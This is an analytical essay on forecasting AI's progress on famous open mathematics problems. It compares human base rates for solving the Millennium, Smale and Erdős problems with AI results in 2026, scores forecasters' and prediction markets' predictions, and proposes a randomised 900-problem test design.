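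By the end of 2025, people had fully solved at least three of the 18 problems on Stephen Smale's 1998 list: the Poincaré conjecture, a question about the Lorenz attractor (a famous example of chaos), and one about how quickly a computer can solve systems of polynomial equations. On average, each open problem had about a 0.7% chance of being solved in a given year.

People solved one problem on the Millennium list in 25 years. With seven problems open for about the first three years and six after that, this is one solution in roughly 155 problem-years, or a rate of 0.65% per problem per year. Dan Mayland, the professional forecaster FRI interviewed, objects to using "one in 25 years" as a base rate because the problems are much older than the list, about 100 years on average. Counting all those years would lower the rate to about 0.14%. But the Clay Mathematics Institute chose only problems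 that were still open in 2000, so any problem solved earlier could not have been on the list. Counting from 2000 is therefore fairer, although a single solution is compatible with any rate from 0.02% to 3.6%.

| Record | Problems | Period | Human hazard rate per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hisano and Sornette | 144 from Wikipedia | Up to January 2012 | 1.0% a year |
| Bergal | Conjectures from Wikipedia | Up to 2020 | 0.6% |
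| Hilbert's list | 21 of the 23 | 1900–2000 | 0.6% to 1.9% |
| Smale's list | 18 | 1998–2025 | 0.7% |
| Millennium Prize Problems | 7 | 2000–2025 | 0.65% |

The lists overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. For example, Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture counts on both modern lists, and the Riemann hypothesis is on all three named lists. Still, nothing in the table suggests that people solve famous problems at anywhere near 5% a year.

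In 2026, AI was instrumental in settling two more of Smale's problems, the Jacobian conjecture in July and the Riemann hypothesis in November, when Alpöge released the full proof he had found with Claude. If OpenAI's forced blow-up also answers Smale's version of the Navier–Stokes problem, the total is three in about four months, as many as people had fully solved in 27 years.

### The Erdős problems before and after AI

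Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems is the best single list for comparing people with AI, because it is long and has a record from both periods. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 problems on it changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, or between five and six a month. The site had 640 open problems in September 2025, so the yearly rate was about 10%, roughly ten times the rate for famous conjectures.

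The rate of new solutions was lower than the 111 changes suggest, since some came from people finding or verifying old proofs. The site probably also sped up work on the problems. Erdős had scattered them over more than 1,000 papers, and many got their first serious attention when Bloom put them in one place. That pace can't continue once the easier problems have been solved.

*Erdős problems in the AI era*, a web page that compares saved copies of Bloom's database, recorded 177 problems changing to "resolved" between September 2025 and 17 October 2026. That is about 13 a month, 2.4 times the earlier pace. The number of open problems still rose slightly, from 640 to 645, because Bloom kept adding new ones, so it is a poor measure of progress.

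AI does not account for the whole increase. Bloom added a comments section in August 2025, when the second period begins, and it quickly attracted people who worked on the problems together, some of them without AI. In November 2025 Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer-service company, posted his own progress on Problem 1102 and defended it against an objection from Terence Tao.

The database doesn't record who solved each problem, so we can't divide the solutions exactly between people and AI. But Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reported in February 2026 that AI had helped to move about 100 Erdős problems to "solved" since October. From October to January the tracker recorded only 80 changes, plus 24 problems that Bloom added as already resolved. If both counts are about right, AI had some part in nearly all of them. Most of that help was literature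 search, and a model had found a new proof with little human input in only a few cases.

The monthly figures don't show a steady acceleration. The tracker recorded 94 changes in the six months to February 2026 and 69 in the next six, although the models had improved greatly. The most likely reason is that the first wave had already found the forgotten solutions and solved the easy problems.

The hardest problems, by contrast, were solved faster than people alone could plausibly have solved them. Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark contains 68 such problems, all open in August 2026, and 17 had solutions by 29 October. If people solved 1% a year, they would be expected to solve about 0.2 of the 68 in three months. Even at 10% a year, the expected number would be less than two.

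Leech and colleagues counted 90 problems from the AI-ranked top 500 in OpenAI's October release, and the same comparison works for these. At 1% a year, people would settle about five of the 500 each year. If only 57 of the 90 are full solutions, in line with the 63% that OpenAI claimed for the whole release, that would still be 11 years of human progress, or 19 at AI Impacts' lower rate.

A much rougher comparison covers all of mathematics. Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) quotes a post in which Will Depue asked two AI models to rank the discoveries of the last three years. In Claude Fable 5.1's top 100, AI had made 87 and people 13. A model's ranking is weak evidence of importance, especially when someone has just shown it a long list of AI results, but this one would have to be very wrong for people to have made more of the top discoveries than AI.

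### The chance that AI is first

Suppose that AI solves a problem at a constant rate a and people solve it at a constant rate h. In any short period, the chance of a solution by AI is proportional to a and the chance of a solution by people is proportional to h. Whenever the first solution comes, the chance that it is AI's is therefore

a/(a + h)

This assumes that AI can already attempt the problem. If it will only be able to after T years, people must first fail to solve the problem for that long, which has probability e^(−hT). The chance that AI is first becomes

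e^(−hT) × a/(a + h)

The same formula gives the chance that AI produces the next solution on a short list, if a and h are the combined rates for all the problems. For the six Millennium problems that were open before 2026, Hisano and Sornette's rate of 1% a year for each problem makes h 6% a year. If AI becomes able to solve such problems five years from now, and then solves them at 12% a year, twice the human rate, the chance that people solve none of them before then is e^(−0.3), or 74%. From that point AI has a two-in-three chance of solving one first, so its overall chance is about 49%.

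In this example, AI's chance of solving a problem first is at most 74%, however fast it becomes, because there is about a one-in-four chance that people solve the problem before AI starts. Even a forecaster who expects an enormously capable AI in five years has to account for that possibility. If that AI took ten years to arrive instead of five, its overall chance of being first would fall to 37%.

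The choice between the two studies matters almost as much. Using AI Impacts' rate makes h about 3.6% a year for six problems and raises the chance that AI is first from 49% to 64%. The two estimates come from similar lists of conjectures, and both are well within the range consistent with the Millennium record.

AI reached its first Millennium solution about six years after isinlor asked the question in August 2020, if the Navier–Stokes result counts. The chance that people would solve none of the six problems in that time was about 69% at the higher rate and 80% at the lower one. So the lack of a human solution was much as the historical record suggested, and the surprise was how quickly AI solved one.

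### When AI's rate doesn't stay constant

The formula's weakest assumption is that a, AI's rate, stays constant. Suppose AI's rate for the six problems together is now 1% a year and people's is 6%. If both rates stay fixed, AI has about a 14% chance of solving the next problem first. If AI's rate doubles every year while the human rate stays the same, its chance is about 73%. A forecaster who measured both of today's rates perfectly could still wrongly favor people, because most of AI's chance comes from later years, when it would be much better than it is now.

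Nobody knows whether smooth doubling is the right model, since AI's solutions have tended to arrive in batches. A wrong guess about growth can add far more error to a forecast than the twofold difference between studies' estimates of the human rate.

### The same AI on a new list and an old one

The formula also measures how much an old list distorts the race. In the earlier example of 100 new problems, people have a hazard rate of 10% on the easier half and 0.5% on the harder half. If AI's rate is 2% on every problem, it is first on 2/(2 + 10), or 17%, of the easier problems and 2/(2 + 0.5), or 80%, of the harder ones. Across the whole list, it is first on about 48%.

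If AI starts only after people have worked on the list for 50 years, people will already have solved nearly all the easier problems. AI will then be first on about 79% of those that remain, although it is no better at mathematics.

| | New list | Still open after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI is first on an average problem | 48% | 79% |
| Chance that AI solves the next problem on the list | 28% | 78% |

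The second row is lower for the new list because the first problems to be solved are mostly the easier ones, where people do best. Someone who stopped watching after the first few solutions would think people were well ahead, although AI would eventually be the first to solve almost half the problems.

The distortion occurs only if AI's rate varies less between problems than the human rate does. If AI were always 40% as fast as people, at 4% on the easier half and 0.2% on the harder half, it would be first on 29% of the problems whichever list is used. Real AI is probably somewhere between the two cases. It does much worse on hard Erdős problems than on obscure ones, but it has solved a few old conjectures far sooner than one would expect from the human record.

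### The human baseline is disappearing

The formula treats a and h as separate numbers, but people now use AI in much of their work. Javier Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine in the spring of 2026 that he spent about two-thirds of his time using it. By August, Van Doorn, who had worked on Problem 1102 without AI, had told the magazine that AI should get most of the credit for many of his recent papers. Other mathematicians may use AI much less, but a solution by either of these two in 2026 would be poor evidence of what people can do unaided.

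AI can also speed up people who don't use it directly. After OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture, four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another old Erdős conjecture. The sum-product conjecture is, roughly, that adding or multiplying the members of a set of numbers must produce either very many sums or very many products. The four found a set of real numbers for which the number of sums and the number of products both grow more slowly than expected, although the conjecture for whole numbers is still open. This counts as a human result, but the idea behind it had recently come from AI.

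Other mathematicians are leaving problems to AI. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped trying because he sees "no point anymore". Tao has also stepped away from the Erdős community to concentrate on his work. When people stop trying, h falls, and AI becomes more likely to be first even if it hasn't improved. If AI and people both solve a problem at 5% a year, each is equally likely to be first. If half the people working on it give up and h falls to 2.5%, AI's chance rises to two in three.

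AI also cuts human attempts short, so we can't know how long they would have taken. Timothy Gowers has twice spent considerable time on a problem that GPT-5.6 Pro then solved at its first attempt, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about which problems computers can't solve even approximately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote, in a post that Zvi quotes, that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her.

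A statistician could still try to estimate the human baseline with the Kaplan–Meier method, by treating each problem that AI solves as one that dropped out of the study. But this works only if people were no closer to solving the problems that drop out than the ones that stay. AI may well be more likely to solve problems that people are actively working on, since those have the most recent literature and the most people ready to give them to a model. The remaining problems would then be ones that nobody was close to solving, and people would look slower than they were.

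New problems may also become harder to track. The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) reports that researchers have stopped putting open conjectures at the end of their papers for fear bots will collect them, and that others are publishing early so AI doesn't beat them. In Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics*, Tristan Buckmaster suggests that the October release wiped out the whole research programmes of many early-career mathematicians. Some of them now fear they contributed to the results by using AI tools, and they may talk less openly about their work. If mathematicians keep their best questions private, future lists will contain fewer of the problems that people are about to solve.

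The last long record of people solving problems mostly without AI therefore ends at about August 2025. Its rates are already a little out of date, and researchers can't update them by watching what mathematicians do now. AI companies have also searched the same problems several times since then, so even mathematicians who agreed to work without AI would not start from the same list.

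## What did forecasters expect, and how did they do?

In 2025 the typical forecaster expected AI to solve its first Millennium problem in the 2030s and the Riemann hypothesis to stay open until the late 2050s. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026, and Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis ten weeks later. Both came much earlier than forecast. But several of the forecasts were about approval by a journal or the Clay Mathematics Institute, which could take until the 2030s, so some of the forecasters may still turn out to be right.

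### The LEAP panel

In 2025 FRI asked its LEAP panel how likely AI was to solve a Millennium problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The panel included 60 superforecasters, people with very accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and more than 330 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, but it had no separate group of mathematicians.

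For 2030, the median expert gave 20.4% and the median superforecaster gave 20.5%. For 2040, the median expert gave 60%, but a quarter of the experts gave 81% or more and another quarter gave 30% or less.

The two groups' close agreement fits their earlier record. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts that 169 superforecasters and subject experts made in 2022. On the 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall. FRI therefore had no obvious reason to trust one group over the other on the Millennium problems.

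### How Dan Mayland got to 40%

Dan Mayland, the professional forecaster whom FRI interviewed, gave probabilities of 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. He took "solved" to mean that the Clay Mathematics Institute had recognised the solution. His 2027 figure was low because the institute waits two years after publication, so a solution could count by the end of that year only if someone published it by the end of 2025 and the institute approved it almost immediately.

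Mayland liked this detail because of how forecasters are scored. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 2% scores 0.0004 and a forecast of 20% scores 0.04.

For the later deadlines, he lowered his estimate because the problems were old and people had solved only one of the seven. He wasn't sure whether AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks were relevant, since those tests don't require years of thought about a single problem.

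The biggest influence on Mayland's forecast was a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In early 2025 Hassabis said the company might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium problem, and later press reports suggested that the problem was Navier–Stokes. Mayland had to decide whether this was a serious estimate or hype. He also tried not to assume that a problem is hard for a machine just because it is hard for people.

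Finally, he imagined that his forecast had failed and asked why. He thought he was more likely to have underestimated AI than overestimated it, because Google DeepMind was already using AI on the problem and the AI wouldn't get worse.

Mayland's 40% for 2030 is the chance that someone publishes a solution by the end of 2028 and the institute recognises it within the next two years. If he thought the institute had a two-in-three chance of doing so in time, he must have put the chance of a suitable solution by 2028 at 60%. On the same assumption, the experts' 20.4% implies about 31%. Mayland suggested that the Clay rules might explain why the panel's forecasts were so low, and he thought that would be fair.

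The 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as no, although AI solved a Millennium problem more than a year before the deadline. The 2030 question is still open, but it will also resolve as no if the institute takes as long over Navier–Stokes as it did over Perelman's proof.

### Metaculus in November 2025

Forecasters on Metaculus were answering several related questions at the same time, including isinlor's question about who would solve the next Millennium problem.

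| Question | Forecasters | Forecast in November 2025 | Middle 50% of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI solve the next Millennium problem? | 230 | 38% | Not applicable |
| When will anyone solve the next one? | 61 | September 2031 | October 2028 to February 2036 |
| When will an AI, operating independently, solve one and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal? | 20 | June 2035 | Before 2030 to March 2044 |
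| When will someone solve the Riemann hypothesis? | 21 | December 2059 | Not given |

In about November 2024, forecasters gave AI a 40% chance of solving the next problem and expected the next solution in October 2031. During the following year, AI models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but forecasters lowered the chance to 38% and moved the expected date by just a month. Only the date for an independent AI solution changed much, from October 2039 to June 2035.

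Another Metaculus question, *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, from clearthis and Caracoa, covered the period before July 2025. The 73 people who answered gave a median probability of 1%, and no AI solved one in that time.

Few people answered the question about an independent AI solution, so its figures could change easily. In mid-2025, with 16 forecasters, Metaculus gave a median of July 2036 and a 27.8% chance of a solution before 2030. With 17, the median was seven months earlier, in December 2035, but the chance of a solution before 2030 was slightly lower, at 26.5%.

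### Do the Metaculus numbers fit together?

If AI and people both solve Millennium problems at constant rates, a median wait of 5.8 years for the next solution implies a combined rate of about 12% a year (0.693 ÷ 5.8). A 38% chance that AI solves the next problem makes AI's own rate 38% of that, or about 4.5% a year. At that rate, AI's median wait is about 15 years, which gives 2041. Metaculus forecasters expected an AI solution sooner, by June 2035, even though their question had stricter rules, which should have made the date later.

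The numbers do fit if AI starts late and then works quickly. Suppose people solve the six problems at a combined rate of 9.7% a year, and AI starts in November 2030 at 15% a year. The median date for the next solution is then September 2031, and AI's median date is June 2035. The formula for an AI that starts late puts its chance of solving the next problem at:

e^(−0.097 × 5) × 0.15/(0.15 + 0.097) = 37%

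This is almost exactly the 38% on Metaculus. The reasoning is simple enough that many forecasters may have thought something similar and expected AI to become able to solve such problems around 2030.

However, it requires people to solve problems faster than they have in the past. A combined rate of 9.7% a year is about 1.6% for each problem, while the historical studies found 0.6% and 1%. Forecasters may have expected mathematicians to get faster by using AI, and may have counted their solutions as human.

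The date for the Riemann hypothesis, December 2059, is harder to reconcile with the others. The other three answers don't fit constant rates, and if AI joins in 2030, as in the example above, the median date for a typical problem is about 2045. December 2059 is close to what we would expect if all six problems were equally hard and the rates never changed. The median wait for any particular problem would then be six times the wait for the first solution, or 35 years, which gives late 2060.

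Forecasters also gave May 2052 for the Yang–Mills problem and September 2072 for P versus NP, so the late dates weren't limited to the Riemann hypothesis, which they might have thought was harder than average. They seem to have allowed for AI's progress when forecasting whether AI or a human would solve the next problem, but much less when forecasting dates for particular problems. The mismatch may also be because different people answered each question, since only 21 forecast the individual dates.

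OpenAI's result came five years before forecasters' median date for the next solution. They had given only a 25% chance of a solution before October 2028. If the result counts as a solution by AI, it settles isinlor's question in AI's favour. The question about an independent solution can't resolve as yes until a journal publishes the proof.

### Bets on the Millennium problems

In July 2025, the question *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* traded at 31% on Manifold, a play-money site where prices serve as probabilities. The rules require peer review or acceptance by the Clay Mathematics Institute, and they bar people from adding new mathematical insights. Metaculus forecasters gave a similar event about 28% at about the same time, so the two sites agreed quite well when their criteria matched.

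Traders on Manifold's *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* could also bet on a five-year period for AI's first solution. In July 2025, they put 31% on 2025–2029, 33% on 2030–2034 and the rest on later dates. The average predicted date was March 2034. The Navier–Stokes result came in 2025–2029, the period traders had rated second most likely, two points behind 2030–2034.

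Some prices were surprisingly high given the rules. In April 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will at least one of the remaining Millenium Problems be solved* gave a 47% chance of a solution before 2030. The question requires a proof recognised by the Clay Mathematics Institute, which waits two years after publication, so someone would have to publish a solution by the end of 2027. Traders either expected one very soon or had overlooked the wait.

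In a comment on that market, a user called YuxiLiu calculated a base rate. The seven problems had been open for a total of about 500 years and one had been solved, so each had about a 1/500 chance of being solved per year. For six problems over seven years, that gives 8.4%, which YuxiLiu rounded up to 9%. The weak assumption is that the future rate will equal the past average. Another user compared this to predicting no new iPhone next year because people had produced only a dozen models in 350,000 years. A third user estimated 12–13% if AI made little difference, and about one in three after allowing for a 75% chance that AI would roughly triple the productivity of mathematics research.

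In May 2026, four months before OpenAI's announcement, Manifold's *Will an unsolved millenium prize problem be solved by AI* was priced at 27%. The title gives the deadline as "by the end of 2028", but a commenter noticed that the market closes at the end of 2027. Traders who relied on the title would have accepted a higher price because of the extra year, so the 27% is harder to interpret than most market prices.

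### Bets on longer lists

The market on 129 conjectures from Wikipedia is a more useful forecast of the event because a posted proof can count before a journal publishes it. In December 2025, Manifold traders gave AI a 13% chance of solving one of the 129 before 2027 and a 43% chance before 2030. By April 2026 those chances had risen to 29% and 53%. In June the first was down to 21%. OpenAI had disproved the unit distance conjecture in May, but that conjecture wasn't on the list.

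The Jacobian conjecture is on the list, but Alpöge's July counterexample may not count because the two-dimensional case is still open. The Unique Games Conjecture is also on the list, and OpenAI's October release included a proof. If mathematicians accept the proof and people did less than 10% of the work, the market should pay out for 2026. The Riemann hypothesis is a weaker candidate under these rules because Alpöge steered the proof.

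Traders gave the highest probability to the question with the broadest list of problems. In July 2025 they put the chance that AI would solve an important conjecture before 2030 at 71%. Manifold's rules for that question count anything in the Open Problem Garden, Guy's book or the Clay list. A journal must publish the solution and attribute it to AI. The AI's main idea must also fit into a summary of 5,000 words and 2,000 mathematical symbols, from which a mathematician could probably have finished the proof within a year. A very long proof built from hundreds of separate ideas might fail that test, even if the problem is famous, while a short counterexample could easily pass.

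Traders in Manifold's market *Will an AI make a new breakthrough on an unsolved math problem* gave about even odds that an AI would solve a problem from Epoch AI's highest tier by the end of 2027. Their estimate was 49% in March 2026 and 53.4% in June. The market's creator promised to follow Epoch AI's decisions about credit, but might have to make the decision if Epoch AI labels a solution "human + AI".

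A shorter-term forecast shows how a benchmark's editors can affect the outcome. Metaculus asked how many AI-solved problems the official FrontierMath Open Problems index would show on 1 May 2026. Forecasters put 29.3% on two and 8.1% on more than two. The answer was one or fewer. But in March, Epoch AI had removed a problem with an AI-generated solution because the problem wasn't notable enough. Had it stayed, the count might have been two.

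### After Navier–Stokes

After OpenAI's announcement, superforecasters interviewed by FRI gave a 10% chance that someone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026, according to Understanding AI. They must have been forecasting a solution rather than a Clay award, since the Clay rules make an award by then impossible.

The superforecasters' 10% was already well above the historical rate. Suppose they gave it in mid-September, with three and a half months left. At 1% a year for each of the five remaining problems, the chance of a solution in that time is about 1.5%. Their forecast was about seven times as high, and at a constant rate it implies a 30% chance of another solution within a year.

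Forecasters were less optimistic about the Riemann hypothesis itself. According to Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the date forecast on Metaculus was in the 2040s in July and about 2035 just before the proof. Zvi thinks the real expectation was somewhat earlier than 2035, because many Metaculus users don't keep their forecasts up to date. He also quotes Terence Tao, who said 35 days before the announcement that a proof needed "something beyond current AI" and might come in 2050. OpenAI had published its proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis about ten days before Tao said this.

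A Claude model gave a 0.05% chance of a proof within a particular 40-day period and described anything above 0.5% as "badly miscalibrated". At a constant rate, the median date of 2035 on Metaculus implies a chance of nearly 1% in any 40 days, almost 20 times Claude's forecast. Zvi says Claude's biggest mistake was failing to consider why anyone was asking. A very specific question about a proof in the next few weeks is some evidence that a proof already exists.

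Some people did better. In December 2024 Matt Schwartz bet Daniel Litt $200, at even odds, that someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026. Schwartz won six weeks before the deadline. Zvi points out that Litt could have hedged, since others would have given him much better odds. The bet shows only that Litt thought the chance was below 50%.

On 20 July 2026 a social media user called Myk posted a story in which the hypothesis is proved on 21 November, the day the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib confirmed the real proof. But in the story the proof fits into a single post, and someone overturns Gödel's theorem a few months later. So many people post about AI that one of them was likely to guess the right week by luck.

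Traders also forecast who would prove it. In February 2026, on Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, they gave 75% to no proof, 20% to a collaboration between people and AI, 3% to AI alone and 1.7% to people alone. They were too pessimistic about the date but correctly favored a collaboration over the other kinds of proof, giving it about four-fifths of the 24.7% they assigned to any proof. In April, traders gave a 3% chance on Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?*, and the first proof came from a different company.

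### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier scores in the table are based on whether the event itself has happened, ignoring any journal or prize requirement. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

| Event | Forecast | Made | Happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a Millennium problem before July 2025 | 1% | About November 2024 | No | 0.0001 |
| AI solves the next Millennium problem | 38% | November 2025 | Yes | 0.38 |
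| Someone proves the Riemann hypothesis by 2028 | 25% | February 2026 | Yes | 0.57 |
| A Google DeepMind team solves Navier–Stokes by the end of 2026 | 13% | March 2026 | Not so far | 0.02 |
| OpenAI is first to prove the Riemann hypothesis | 3% | April 2026 | No | 0.001 |
| AI solves one of 129 conjectures before 2027 | 29% | April 2026 | Yes | 0.50 |
| AI solves a Millennium problem by the end of 2027 | 27% | May 2026 | Yes | 0.53 |
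| Another Millennium problem falls by the end of 2026 | 10% | Autumn 2026 | Yes | 0.81 |

The average is 0.35, so answering 50% every time would have scored better. The forecasters did well on questions about a particular company or an early deadline, but badly on questions about whether anyone would succeed.

Still, the table can't prove that the forecasters were bad at forecasting. All five misses came from the same few months, and probably all happened because AI got better at research mathematics faster than people expected. That makes them closer to one large mistake than to five separate ones. If AI progress had stalled in 2026, nearly all the low forecasts would have looked good.

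A single outcome also can't refute a 10% forecast, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. It can only change how much to trust the forecaster. Suppose two people had seemed equally reliable, and the first gave a 10% chance of another Millennium solution in 2026 while the second gave 50%. The outcome was five times as likely on the second person's view, so the chance that the second had the better view rises from 50% to 83%. That is a reason to trust the second person more, but there is still a one-in-six chance that the first was right and unlucky. Bad luck is a much less plausible explanation for Claude's forecast of 0.05%.

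Scores for forecasts of official recognition could look very different. Mayland will probably get an almost perfect score for his 2% forecast for 2027. The panel's 20% forecast for 2030 will score 0.04 if the Clay Mathematics Institute is slow and 0.64 if it is quick, and neither score will be much evidence of how well the panel understood AI.

### Why were forecasters surprised?

Human base rates explain only some of the surprise, because most forecasters had already gone well above them. YuxiLiu's 9% did come directly from the historical record, and the age of the problems lowered Mayland's estimate. But if people had a 1% chance per year of solving each of six problems, they would have about a 22% chance of solving at least one by the end of 2029, and traders gave 47% even with the Clay requirement. The 10% forecast for the last few months of 2026 was also higher than the historical rate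 would suggest.

Strict criteria account for much more of the gap on the LEAP panel and on questions that require peer review. They can't explain the low prices on the 129 conjectures, where a posted proof was enough, or a Metaculus forecast of 2035 for the Riemann hypothesis. The forecasts that were furthest off had fairly lenient rules.

Forecasters also discounted what AI companies said. In March 2026, Manifold traders gave the Google DeepMind team working on Navier–Stokes only a 13% chance, although Hassabis had said in January 2025 that a solution was a year to a year and a half away. OpenAI announced its solution about 20 months after he spoke, so he was nearly right about the date, though apparently wrong about which company would solve it.

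Discounting the companies' claims was reasonable, because in October 2025 an OpenAI manager had announced ten solutions to Erdős problems that turned out to be in old papers. But traders who doubted that Google DeepMind would succeed could still have treated Hassabis's statement as evidence about the whole industry, since several companies had models of similar ability. Mayland relied most on that statement, and his forecast of 40% for 2030 was about twice the panel's median.

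The speed of progress in 2026 best explains the largest misses. Forecasters had done well the year before. In an AI Digest survey reported by Epoch AI, 421 people predicted how AI would do on various benchmarks by the end of 2025. For the original FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, their median forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. The respondents weren't typical, since half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, but they could clearly predict a rising score.

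Forecasters have no such score to extrapolate for a Millennium problem, because AI's total stays at zero until it solves one. In August 2026, a research version of Claude tried and failed to solve the Riemann hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week earlier. Alpöge released the proof about three months later.

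The blog Planned Obsolescence expected rapid AI progress but still underestimated it in mathematics. In January 2026 it gave AI an 80% chance of solving the hardest problem at that year's Olympiad, and a 20% chance of writing, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. Several AI systems got perfect scores at the Olympiad in July. By 13 August the blog considered the second prediction "beaten in spirit", although AI might still not have been able to write up the research well enough. Planned Obsolescence (2026) concluded that AI was reaching milestones 30–50% faster than predicted across several fields, and that mathematics was furthest ahead.

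The changing dates for the Riemann hypothesis suggest that forecasters also reacted too slowly. Metaculus users gave 2059 in November 2025, a date in the 2040s by July 2026 and 2035 by November 2026. Forecasters who expect to bring a date forward next month should do so now, so repeated moves in the same direction are a warning sign, though not proof, because a series of real surprises would produce the same pattern. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, described the proof as a huge surprise even after that year's other events. He had already called OpenAI's October release arguably the most earth-shattering event in the history of mathematics.

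After the proof, some traders may have overcorrected. In a post that Zvi quotes, Patrick McKenzie noted that traders on real-money markets put the chance of someone resolving P versus NP before 2028 above 50%, up from 5% a week earlier. Zvi thought that 5% had been too low but that the jump was an overreaction. Traders also put the chance of a verified solution within the next 37 days at 16%. If the rate were constant, a 50% chance before 2028 would imply only about 6% for those 37 days. The 16% makes sense only if traders suspected that someone already had a proof, and nobody had announced one by early December.

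## What would a fair test look like?

A fair test would give people and AI the same open problems, and neither side would choose them. No existing list meets this standard. Bloom picked the conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős by hand, Gemini picked the OEIS conjectures partly because they suited a machine, and OpenAI has not published the roughly 4,000 problems it gave its model for the October release.

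One possible test lasts two years and uses 900 open problems. The organisers publish half of them at the start and seal the other half by posting a cryptographic fingerprint of the file that lists them. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the problems but lets anyone confirm later that the list hasn't changed.

| Choice | Reason |
|---|---|
| Collect every open problem that editors can find in papers and problem collections from five fields, without asking which ones suit AI. | If somebody filters the pool for one side's strengths, the filter decides part of the result. |
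| Sort the pool by field, by age (under 10 years, 10 to 50, over 50) and by notability, where a notable problem is one that at least two independent teams have published work on. | Success rates differ so much between kinds of problem that a single average would mostly reflect the mix. |
| Draw 30 problems at random from each of the 30 combinations, with at most one from any paper. | Nobody can then pick favourites, and one paper full of conjectures can't dominate the list. |
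| Ask a specialist to confirm that each problem is open and says what its author meant, and redraw any that fail. | Otherwise a forgotten solution or a slip in the wording would count as a discovery. |
| Publish 15 problems from each combination on the first day and seal the other 15. | The sealed half shows how many problems people and AI solve when nobody knows they are part of a test. |
| Give each AI model one attempt at every published problem, with a limit of $300. | Equal budgets make the models comparable. |
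| Let anyone else try too, but include an attempt in the success rates only if its author registered it beforehand and then reported the prompts, the cost and the outcome. | People would otherwise report their successes and keep quiet about their failures. |
| Date a solution from the day its author posts a complete proof, once either Lean or two of three referees have accepted it and a mathematician has approved any Lean statement. | Slow referees then can't decide who was first. |
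| Label each solution "AI alone", "people with AI" or "people alone", using the transcripts, and choose the middle label if the record is unclear. | A fixed rule for doubtful cases removes the advantage of saying little about how one got a solution. |

A solution from an unregistered attempt would still count in the race to be first. It just wouldn't count towards anyone's success rate.

The test for notability is crude, but two people applying it would usually agree, which is less likely if they have to judge whether a problem is "important". If a combination contains fewer than 30 problems, the organisers would use all of them and accept a less precise result for that group.

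### Why 900 problems?

Suppose AI solves 5% of one group of problems and 10% of another. How many problems does each group need before we can tell that the difference isn't luck? Statisticians usually want 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. They also want 5% significance, which means only a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average, the number needed in each group is

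[1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

For 5% and 10%, this comes to about 435. The proposed test has 450 problems in each half and 450 at each level of notability, so it is just large enough for either comparison.

| Success rates to tell apart | Problems needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 2,320 |
| 5% and 10% | 435 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 5% and 20% | 75 |

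Among the benchmarks of unsolved problems, only OEIS Open, with 492 conjectures, has a group this large. FrontierMath: Open Problems has 50 problems, FrontierMath Erdős has 68, and HorizonMath has about 100. With 68 problems in each group, a test could reliably distinguish a rate of 5% only from rates of about 21% or higher.

Comparing two models on the same problems can require fewer problems. If the better model solves everything the weaker one does and more, about 155 problems are enough to distinguish a 5% success rate from a 10% one. If the models' successes are unrelated, the number is again about 435.

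A long list also makes it more likely that people will solve some of the problems during the test. At 1% a year, the rate Hisano and Sornette found for famous conjectures, people would solve about 18 of the 900 problems in two years, but only one or two from a list of 68.

Each combination of field, age and notability has only 30 problems, so the design could show that AI does worse on notable problems in general, but probably not that it does worse on notable problems in one field.

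### What a random sample contains

Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) have already tried random sampling on a smaller scale in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*. They gathered conjectures from recent mathematics preprints, most of them posted after 2 February 2026, and used an AI model to keep the ones that still seemed open. A stronger model then rejected 337 of the remaining 2,261, which left 1,924. They drew 200 papers at random and took one conjecture from each.

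OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried all 200 conjectures first, at a median cost of about $1 each. Two stronger models then tried what was left. Together they offered 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, covering just over 60% of the conjectures. When the models reviewed these answers in fresh sessions, 84% passed, but no expert has checked them.

That 60% isn't a success rate. One "counterexample" was the trivial group, which has a single element, and another was a graph with a single point. The people who posed those conjectures almost certainly meant to exclude such cases and forgot to say so. The models sometimes suggested the missing condition themselves. This is why a specialist would read every statement before the proposed test begins.

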